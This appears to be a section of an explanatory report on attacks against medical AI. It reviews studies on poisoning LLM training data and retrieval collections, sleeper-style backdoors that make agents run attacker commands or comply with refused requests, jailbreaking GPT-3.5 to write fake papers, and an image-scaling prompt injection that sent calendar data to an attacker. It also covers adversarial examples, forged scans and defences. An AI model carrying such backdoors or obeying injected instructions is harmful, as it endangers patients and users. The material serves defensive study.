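The team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these topics appeared more than 14 million times in The Pile. The team got around the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and used it to write false articles in the style of research papers. Producing 50,000 articles cost less than $100. The team then trained small LLMs, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable values), on data in which false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the text, and read hundreds of the models' outputs. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about both the targeted topics and other medical topics.

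For the most widely reported result, the team used a much smaller dose, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles this required cost $5 to generate and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the model's answers contained false information at this dose. The effect is modest, and Tangermann's headline overstates it by calling the whole model "compromised". But even a small rise in bad advice could hurt many people if millions consulted the model.

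The team calculated that poisoning the same share of the two trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, a much larger model from Meta, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Getting the articles into a developer's training data and past its filters is harder than paying for them, but the experiment did not test this because the team mixed the articles in directly.

Five sets of medical questions that developers commonly use to compare models did not reveal the damage, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones. The questions cover all of medicine and are mostly multiple choice, so they can easily miss false claims about a few topics in free text. Models this small probably also do badly on medical exams even without poisoning, which leaves little room for poisoning to lower their scores.

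Poisoned models were also hard to repair. The team tried telling them to follow the best evidence, giving them relevant PubMed abstracts through retrieval, and training them further on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. However, commercial developers train their models to follow instructions and use retrieved text. The team had not done this, and according to the supplement, the results might differ for models with that training.

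### Checking answers against a list of known facts

Alber and colleagues had more success with checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in which each entry links two things by a relationship, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. The graph they used holds 416,302 links, which its makers extracted from PubMed papers.

To run the check, GPT-4 first breaks the model's answer into short statements of the same form. Software then looks for the closest match to each statement in the graph and flags statements for which it finds no support. An early version matched "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to an entry with the opposite meaning, so the team added a step to detect negations.

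The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. These figures make the check look more practical than it is, because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also gives an overall accuracy of 78.1%, which, combined with the other two figures, implies that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7% of answers were harmful, as in the lightly poisoned model, about nine in ten warnings would be false alarms at those error rates, and doctors would soon start ignoring them.

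The graph also has to be up to date, since a correct statement about a new drug would look unsupported until somebody added the drug. But unlike retraining, this approach lets staff find and correct a wrong entry in the graph, as they can in any conventional database.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples to plant a simple backdoor, even as models and their training data grow. Alber and colleagues instead measured their poison as a share of the training data. That measure makes larger models look safer, because the same share of a larger dataset is more text for the attacker to plant.

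The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. According to Anthropic, each one consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise write normally.

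With 100 documents, the attack did not work. With 250, it worked on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share of its training data was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

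The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the backdoor worked about as well.

Larger models learn more from each example, which helps explain why the extra clean text gave so little protection. Another likely reason is that the trigger never appears in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents. In contrast, clean text contains many true claims about vaccines that contradict a false one. The 250-document result may therefore not apply to the kind of poisoning that Alber and colleagues studied.

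A hospital is more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues also tested this case by fine-tuning finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

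Gibberish does limited harm because a cardiologist would notice at once if a referral summary turned into nonsense, whereas a wrong dose could go unnoticed. In a second experiment, the backdoor switched a model's output from English to German, which is also easy to spot. This backdoor slowly faded when the team continued training on clean text only, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

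### Backdoors that survive later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) showed that some backdoors survive later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model in several stages on clean data to make it an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

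In the more dangerous version, the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, in this case a company's name in a file path. When the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request containing the trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of requests, the middle model on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. The largest model almost never did so without the trigger, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. An attacker who uses such a trigger doesn't have to send the victim anything. In a hospital, the trigger might be the name of a drug or clinic, though the researchers didn't test a medical trigger.

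The attack required far more material than the gibberish backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it used about 500,000 documents. When it used 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, and this result came from a single training run. Souly's study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a finished medical agent. However, the backdoor became stronger as the models grew, and commercial models are far larger than those tested. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the computing power to check.

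### Insiders and the "100 to 500 samples" claim

An attacker can corrupt one hospital's model from inside the hospital, without going through the public web. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) considers staff who add data as part of their jobs, such as radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators. A technician who labels images for a training set can deliberately mislabel some of them. Passwords and access controls do not prevent this, because the technician has permission to label the images.

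The paper combines a review of 41 security studies with eight attack scenarios constructed for the paper. It reports medium confidence in five of the scenarios and low confidence in three. Readers can easily miss this because the summary presents the evidence and the scenarios together, although the table separates them.

| Claim by Abtahi and colleagues | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model | Laboratory studies, many using general text and image collections |
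| An insider makes an X-ray model miss pneumonia in one group of patients | Hypothetical scenario, medium confidence |
| One hospital corrupts a cancer model that many hospitals train together | Hypothetical scenario, medium confidence |
| A poisoned model from one supplier reaches 50 to 200 institutions | Hypothetical scenario, medium confidence |
| Hundreds of fake patients feed scripted histories into records through AI scribes | Hypothetical scenario, low confidence, no precedent |
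| Hospitals would take 6 to 12 months, or even years, to detect an attack | The authors' own judgement |

Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, the lower end of Abtahi and colleagues' "100 to 500" range, but they were training models from scratch on web text. The low figure fits experiments on fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier one in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative. Abtahi and colleagues put such results in the same range as experiments on image classifiers, where a sample is a picture. The range supports the claim that a few hundred samples can be enough in a laboratory, but it does not establish a number below which a hospital is safe.

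The estimated delays in detecting poisoning are plausible for some attacks. If a poisoned model missed more cancers in one group of patients, doctors might attribute the difference to known inequalities in care. In organ transplantation, where patient numbers are small and outcomes take years to appear, a bias could go unnoticed for an estimated three to five years. But no hospital has measured how long it takes to find a real poisoning attack, so these figures are useful for planning but should not be treated as data in a risk calculation.

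### Training a model across many hospitals

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without sharing patients' records. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's values. The coordinator combines the changes, usually by averaging them, and sends out the updated model for another round.

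Federated learning protects privacy, but it hides the training data from the people who need to check it. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 records. If one hospital's contribution contains 250 poisoned records, they make up 0.025% of the total, and no other hospital can look at them. An attacker who controls one hospital's system can also leave the records alone and alter the model changes that the hospital sends back.

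Coordinators can discard changes that look very different from the rest, or give them less weight. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past these defences by keeping their changes within the normal range. But a hospital that treats unusual patients will send unusual changes even when no one has tampered with its data, so a strict filter could remove what the shared model most needs to learn about rare diseases.

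### Does privacy law get in the way?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. In their clearest scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to pose as patients. Over 12 to 18 months, they visit clinics and describe scripted symptoms, which AI scribes write into genuine records. When the health system retrains its clinical AI on those records 12 to 18 months later, the model learns the false pattern. Each visit looks normal, so a hospital could find the scheme only by comparing many patients' visits. Most hospitals avoid such large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking privacy law.

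HIPAA and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, do not forbid such searches. Both allow some use of patient data for running health services and keeping them secure. Abtahi and colleagues accept that the difficulties are "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital would have to document its reasons, limit who sees the results and avoid singling out patients unfairly. The argument that privacy rules slow detection is an interpretation of the law, and is not based on a comparison of hospitals that run such searches with hospitals that don't. It gives a reason detection might be slow, but no estimate of how much time the rules add.

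### Poisoned models from suppliers

Few hospitals have the computing power to train a large model, so most start from one that somebody else has trained. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often download shared models and apply them to tasks such as summarising notes. A backdoor in the original model may pass to every hospital that builds on it.

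Abtahi and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of attack, because one poisoned model could affect many institutions and none of them would see the whole pattern. They compare it with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a company's software before it went out to thousands of customers. SolarWinds involved ordinary software, but it shows that attackers can use a supplier to reach its customers. Hu and colleagues' experiment provides evidence that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data.

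A hospital that builds its own model is still exposed to data poisoning. Its staff can poison the training data, and the project will probably start from an outside model. A large vendor may also have more security specialists than a hospital does.

Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models side by side, including older versions and models from different vendors, and asking staff to investigate systematic disagreements. For instance, if a new version suddenly differs from its predecessors on one group of patients, radiologists would review those cases. Nobody has tested this in a hospital, and the researchers don't yet know how many alerts it would produce or what running all the models would cost. Models from different vendors may also have learned from the same poisoned web pages, and so could give the same wrong answer.

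### Poisoning what a model looks up

An attacker can poison the collection that a system searches instead of its training data. Retrieval software converts each text or image in the collection into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar numbers. It does the same with the user's question or image, then picks the items whose numbers are closest. A poisoned item therefore has to be similar enough to the query for the software to pick it, and believable enough for the model to use it.

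Unlike the prompt injections in the previous section, false data doesn't need to contain instructions to corrupt an AI's answers. A guideline with a wrong dose is enough. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that one poisoned document can keep affecting answers across different questions and sessions.

Attackers may not need special access to add false data to a medical collection. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) assumed that such a collection accepts routine updates from users or automated feeds, and used those updates to add false pairs of X-rays and reports. On one set of chest X-rays, their strongest attack lowered a medical model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, from 58.0 to 47.1.

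Many earlier attacks required the attacker to know what users would ask. Yang, Zheng and colleagues removed that requirement in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026). They studied systems that receive a medical image, find similar images and their reports, and use those reports to answer questions. The attacker could not see the model's parameters or the users' queries, but had a sample of images like those in the collection the system searches.

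The attack exploits how similar chest X-rays are to one another. The researchers sorted the sample into 40 groups of similar images and made one poisoned image for each group. They altered each poisoned image's pixels slightly so that the retrieval software would place it near the centre of its group, close to many future queries. (The next section explains how such small changes can have this effect.) The poisoned images made up less than 1% of the collection.

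The researchers then changed the report attached to each image on points where doctors might reasonably disagree. They made a finding sound less severe, replaced a diagnosis with another that looks similar on an X-ray, or recommended a follow-up in six months where the original report called for an immediate scan. Obvious errors did not work well, because the models had enough medical knowledge to override them.

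Across five models, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude 4.5, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average. That average includes many queries for which the software did not retrieve a poisoned item, and the effect was much larger when it did. On multiple-choice questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 74.7 without retrieval, 81.2 with a clean collection, and 44.4 when the software retrieved a poisoned report, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The questions with poisoned reports may have been harder than average, but a gap this large suggests that the model would have done better with no report.

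Simple filters hardly reduced the number of poisoned items the software retrieved. The researchers tried removing unusual images, repetitive or unusual texts, and images that did not match their reports. The poisoned items passed because they looked like normal X-rays with plausible reports.

In the main tests, the model received only the closest report, so it had no true report to compare with the false one. A system that retrieves several reports might do better. The researchers tested only flat images, such as chest X-rays and tissue slides, not CT or MRI scans.

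Unreliable sources can also corrupt a chatbot's answers without any attack. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that when researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. A clinic that promotes a treatment on its website may only want customers, but its pages reach patients through the chatbot in the same way as pages planted by an attacker would.

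Some people do poison AI systems on purpose. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes an online forum with 46,000 followers devoted to the subject, and reports that such groups once got an AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. If a patient acted on a false medical answer, the cause could be hard to trace. Menczer (2026) writes in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when such advice causes harm, no record of it exists outside the company's platform.

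### Checking where data came from

A poisoned record can look normal, so the best clue may be its provenance, the history of who supplied it, when, and what anyone has done to it since. Conventional record systems keep much of this history in their logs, but Abtahi and colleagues note that the image archives used for training often lack it.

A hospital can use provenance, the record of where data came from, before and after an attack. Beforehand, it can exclude anonymous material and limit who may add documents to a retrieval collection. If it later discovers that someone has misused an account, it can find everything that came from that account. It can delete poisoned documents from a retrieval collection the same day, but wrong answers that staff have already copied into records will remain. It can also retrain a model without the suspect data.

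Developers of large models have a harder job because they collect more text than people could read. Hu and colleagues recommend favouring trusted sources and screening the rest, but they warn that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned text, since a small amount can be enough to corrupt a model. Their most effective poisoned documents were written in ordinary prose, so a filter had little to detect.

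Provenance also cannot show that a record is true. A technician's deliberately wrong label comes from a legitimate source, and so does the note from a fake patient's visit. Even PubMed, which Alber and colleagues counted as a safe source, contains papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

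## Why can a tiny change to a scan or sensor reading change an AI's answer?

Poisoning changes what a model learns or looks up. An attacker can instead alter the scan that the model is about to analyze.

Suppose an attacker changes the brightness of every pixel in a chest X-ray by an amount too small to see. An image archive stores and displays the altered X-ray like any other, and the radiologist reaches the same diagnosis. A classifier, a model that sorts images into categories such as "collapsed lung" and "normal", calculates a score from the pixel values. The attacker can choose the changes so that the score crosses the line between the two categories. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

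To define this formally, let *x* be the original image, written as a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let *f*(*x*) be the category the model gives it. The attacker looks for a list of changes, δ, such that

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), where no pixel changes by more than ε

The limit ε has to be small enough that the correct diagnosis stays the same. Usually the attacker also wants it small enough that nobody notices the change.

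### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how this works in a linear classifier, the simplest kind. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score the same way, and together they move it by

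ε × average absolute weight × number of pixels

For an image of 100 by 100 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, that is

0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0

Changing one average pixel by the same amount moves the score by only 0.0001. An image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, which crosses the threshold if a score above 0 means "collapsed lung". In a common type of classifier, this raises the reported probability of a collapsed lung from 38% to 62%.

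Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because about half the changes raise it and half lower it. If all the weights are equally large, random changes of 0.01 per pixel typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore work well on grainy images and pass a hospital's tests on ordinary scans, yet still be very vulnerable to small, deliberate changes.

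Most medical image classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of calculation, so no single weight determines a pixel's effect on the answer. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel on the model's error. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error most, and repeats the process.

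Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because deep networks behave almost like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against that explanation, because the networks it tested responded less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The sum above shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

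Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer another explanation. Images contain patterns that people can't make sense of but that help predict the right label. A model learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can slightly change an image so that they point to a wrong label. If this is right, the weakness comes partly from the same learning that makes the model accurate.

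### What an attacker has to know

The attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient directly, and many models' parameters are public. An attacker without them can submit slightly different versions of an image and see how the answer changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some need only the final label, not the score. An outsider usually can't query a radiology tool inside a hospital's network, but a clinic that submits images to an insurer's system might be able to send many queries.

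The attacker can also avoid querying the target by working out the changes on their own model. These changes often work on the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns, including fragile ones.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested direct and transferred attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, modelled on leading systems of the time. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

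| Images given to the classifier | Retina photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, calculated on the target model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, calculated on another model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible adversarial patch, calculated on another model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Visible patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

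A classifier that guessed between two answers would be right about half the time. The attacked classifiers did much worse because the changes pushed each image towards the wrong answer.

The attackers' model had the same design as the target, which made it easier for the attacks to transfer. That may not be unusual in medicine, where most successful image models start from one of a few publicly available networks, according to Finlayson and colleagues.

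An adversarial patch is a small pattern that changes an AI's answer on almost any image it is added to. An ophthalmologist could stick one to a camera lens, and every photograph would be altered before any software stored it.

### Models that read images and text

Models that accept both images and text have the same weakness. Like retrieval software, they first convert an image into lists of numbers. An attacker can change pixels slightly to make these numbers resemble those of a different image, as Yang and colleagues did with their poisoned X-rays. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 medical images to attack four general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two specialised medical ones.

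The team's software marked the part of each scan that mattered for the diagnosis and left it unchanged. It then altered up to ten squares of background, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The alterations made the background resemble an image carrying a false diagnosis and drew the model's attention away from the diseased area. The team used four public models to calculate the alterations, then tried the altered images on the six targets.

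In one example, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal. The attack's score, from 0 to 1, combined the harm to the diagnosis, as judged by an LLM, with how well the image kept its appearance. The attack scored about 0.41 on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.67 on the smaller open model InternVL. These scores do not show what share of diagnoses were wrong. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, more than 90% of attacks made BioMedLLaMA-Vision, one of the two medical models, choose the wrong category.

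The attack was weaker when the changes were harder to see. Cutting the limit on changes from 16 brightness levels to 4 reduced Gemini's harm score from 0.48 to 0.33. The attack may also work less well on tissue slides, which have little background to alter.

### Attacks on image scaling

Many image models accept only small images, often 224 by 224 pixels, so other software shrinks each scan first. Some shrinking methods ignore most of the image. For example, keeping every tenth pixel in each direction of a 2,240 by 2,240 image uses 1% of its pixels. An attacker who changes only those pixels can make the small image show something else, such as another person's healthy lungs, while the full-size scan still looks unaltered to a radiologist.

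Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that the attacker needs to know only the method used to shrink the image and its final size. The attack would succeed even against a model that no adversarial example could mislead, because the shrunken image the model receives is already the wrong picture, and the model classifies that picture correctly.

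Unlike adversarial examples, this flaw has a reliable fix. Software can shrink images by averaging all the pixels, so that no small group of them determines the result. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes the attack as nearly 100% effective on vulnerable software but trivial to prevent. Detection can help show whether somebody has tried it. Quiring and colleagues' methods caught 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole image. For changes to a small area, their best method caught 90%, but an attacker who knew about it could evade it.

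Companies have been slow to apply the fix. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits reports successful attacks on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant. In one attack, shrinking the image revealed hidden instructions that made the AI tool send the user's calendar data to the attacker. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the harmless full-size image while the model received the shrunken one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image that the model receives.

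### Forged scans that deceive people too

A forger changes what the scan appears to show, so the attack works even in a hospital that has no AI. The archive displays the forged scan, and the radiologist takes it to be real. AI has made such forgeries much easier to produce.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung cancer to CT scans or removes it. They trained one network to fill missing blocks of a scan with cancerous tissue and another to fill them with healthy tissue. Each was trained against a separate network whose task was to tell its output from real scans. To alter a patient's scan, the software cuts out a small block, generates a replacement and pastes it in, all within milliseconds.

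Three radiologists then read 70 altered and 30 genuine scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of cases where the software had added it to the scan, and judged the patient healthy in 94% of cases where the software had removed it. Even after the team warned them about the tampering, they misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with cancer added and 87% of those with cancer removed. An AI model for lung cancer screening misdiagnosed every altered scan. The team also secretly connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital and intercepted its images, which showed that an attacker could get access to the scans.

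Forgers no longer need to train their own networks. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries on real X-rays and ones generated by ChatGPT. Before they knew what the study was about, only 41% noticed that some images were artificial. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Four AI models scored between 57% and 85%. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* (2026), the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on real and fake images alike, so the fakes showed fractures and other findings as convincingly as real X-rays do. The fakes were entirely invented images, which would suit a false injury claim. To change a particular patient's diagnosis, a forger would more likely alter the existing scan, as Mirsky and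 colleagues did.

A digital fingerprint could reveal both forgeries and adversarial changes. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, suggest that the scanner calculate a short code from each image at capture and store it securely. If even one pixel changed afterwards, the image would no longer match its stored code. This wouldn't help against a patch on the lens, because the picture would already be altered when the camera fingerprinted it.

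### Sensor readings and sound

Someone who spoofs a sensor makes a system accept readings that the sensor never took. If a false signal shows a normal oxygen level for a patient who can't breathe, a simple alarm, an AI monitor and a nurse who relies on the reading will all miss the problem. Conventional systems have always had this weakness.

A signal that looks right to a doctor can still mislead a learned model. A conventional alarm that sounds when the heart rate passes 120 beats a minute depends on one number, which an attacker has to change to silence it. A model that classifies heart rhythms may use the whole electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A ten-second ECG from 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, contains 60,000 values, so tiny changes to many of them can add up, as they do in an image.

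*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (2024) notes that attackers can also craft a single pattern that misleads a neural network when added to any sample. An attacker on a patient's home network who had such a pattern wouldn't have to calculate new changes for every heartbeat. They would still have to get it past the monitor's noise filters and any encryption on the connection, which is probably harder.

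The owner of the data faces fewer obstacles to altering it. Finlayson and colleagues describe how a company testing a drug could add adversarial noise to patients' post-treatment wearable readings so that a regulator's algorithm would measure an improvement.

Small changes to audio can also change an AI's output. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers altered a recording so slightly that it sounded almost the same, but speech recognition software transcribed it as whatever text they had chosen. An AI scribe that listens to a consultation relies on the same kind of software. An attacker would have to alter the recording or play a sound in the room that still changed the transcript after the microphone picked it up.

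### Inputs that use up computing time

Some inputs are meant to slow a system down, whatever answer it gives. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks and count them as attacks on availability. Researchers have developed them for both image and language models, and the attacker only needs to be able to send queries.

An LLM does a round of calculation for every token it writes, so a message that provokes a very long answer takes much more computing power than an ordinary one. An agent can waste even more by repeating searches. Attackers can also overload a conventional website, but they usually have to send a flood of requests, which is easier to notice than a few that each use a lot of computing power. A hospital can limit the length of answers, the number of searches and the time spent on each request, but limits that are too tight will also cut off work on patients with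 long records.

### Why not just swap the scan?

One objection is that anyone who can alter a scan has easier ways to do harm. An intruder in the image archive could delete the scan, swap two patients' images or add a fake tumour. Unlike an adversarial example, which misleads only the model, these changes would also mislead the radiologist.

This is a good argument about intruders, but it overlooks people who submit images as part of their job and profit from the answer. In the United States, insurers often pay doctors for each procedure. Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if its classifier finds signs of melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could send a photograph of someone else's melanoma, but the insurer could detect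 this by comparing it with earlier images, since skin images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial change reduces that risk because the picture still shows the patient's own mole. If the dermatologist uses it only on borderline moles, a human reviewer may be unable to say that the classifier was wrong.

Insurers also have an incentive to alter images. If an insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier finds severe disease, it could alter mildly positive images to avoid paying.

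Much of this behaviour already exists in simpler forms. Some doctors bill for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Others report only true diagnoses but choose the ones insurers are more likely to cover. For example, the Endocrine Society advised on its website against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse, and recommended listing the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Dermatologists could similarly rotate the camera until the classifier gives the answer they want.

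Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that many such "attacks" by physicians resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that countering them may do more harm than good. This point is supported by one of Finlayson and colleagues' own examples, in which a doctor adds carefully chosen phrases to a record so that an algorithm will approve a painkiller the patient badly needs.

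Fraud is a convincing motive for attacks, but the argument depends on insurers letting a classifier decide whether to pay. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Fraudsters may not need sophisticated attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial images among 4,600 uncertain cases from a commercial detector of fake login pages. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred the images.

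### Defences and what they cost

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer creates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them, correctly labelled, along with ordinary images. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiment on handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The model was still 81.4% confident on average in its wrong answers, so users could not have relied on low confidence scores to spot them.

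The improvement usually comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that adversarial training on skin images reduced successful attacks by 58%, lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12% and made training take 1.8 times as long. These figures are weak evidence because the paper's methods section describes only an experiment with poisoned training images. But the trade-off is consistent with the wider research that Vassilev and colleagues review.

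Adversarial training, like most defences for AI, is not guaranteed to stop a new attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that evaded 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences.

Certified robustness does offer a guarantee. In randomized smoothing, software makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a mathematical proof shows that no change below a certain total size could alter it. To measure the total size, the proof squares the change to each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. For the earlier example, that gives

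√(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.0

A guarantee that covered changes up to 0.5 would therefore not cover that attack, even though nobody could see it. The noise also hides fine detail and lowers accuracy, and only some scans get a guarantee. Another approach, formal verification, analyses the network's calculations to prove that its answer can't change, but it takes too much computing to apply easily to large networks.

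Even a certified answer may be wrong, since the proof shows only that small changes won't alter it. If the model misses a tumour on the original scan, it will also miss it on slightly altered copies. A certificate also doesn't protect against a forged tumour, or against an attack that replaces the scan with a different image when software shrinks it.

A hospital has to weigh this protection against the resulting loss of accuracy. For every 10,000 scans, each percentage point of lost accuracy means 100 more wrong answers, whether or not anyone attacks the system. That loss is probably too large for a tool that helps a radiologist inside a hospital, where few outsiders can alter the images. It may be acceptable for an insurer's automatic check, where the people who submit the images have money at stake.

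## Where do patient data go when an AI tool processes them?

The attacks described so far work by putting something into an AI system, but an attacker can also steal data the system has kept. An AI tool may leave copies of a patient's data with several companies after answering a single question.

### One question from a cardiologist

The cardiologist who received the referral letter might ask the hospital's assistant whether the 71-year-old man has ever had a serious bleed. The assistant sends the model the question and passages retrieved from the patient's record. Several pages of his history may leave the hospital this way, including passages unrelated to bleeding. If the cardiologist asks a follow-up question, the assistant usually sends the earlier conversation again, because the model needs it in its context.

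In a common arrangement, the request passes through two outside companies. The hospital buys the assistant from a vendor, and the vendor pays a model provider to run the LLM. The vendor may save conversations so doctors can reopen them. Both companies may also keep logs, which engineers use to trace faults and misuse. Some logs hold only the time and size of each request, while others hold the full text.

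Retrieval can create another copy of patient data. The software stores an index of the numbers it uses to compare passages, often beside the passages themselves. Researchers have reconstructed much of the wording of short passages from these numbers, even though a person can't read them. A hospital should therefore protect the index as carefully as the patient record.

Under HIPAA, an outside company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital is a business associate. The hospital must sign a business associate agreement with the company, which limits how the company may use the data and requires it to report breaches. A vendor that passes the data to a model provider needs a similar agreement with that provider.

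| Where a copy may remain | Who usually holds it | For how long | Under what contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's application: question, record passages and answer | Vendor | As long as the contract allows | Agreement between hospital and vendor |
| The model provider's servers: the full context and answer | Model provider | Only while answering, under no-retention terms; otherwise for the period in its terms | Agreement between vendor and provider, or hospital and provider |
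| Logs | Vendor, provider or both | On each company's own schedule | The same agreements, if they cover logs |
| Saved conversations | Vendor or hospital | Until a user or a schedule deletes them | Agreement between hospital and vendor |
| Retrieval index | Hospital or vendor | Until somebody deletes or rebuilds it | None if the hospital runs it; otherwise the vendor's agreement |

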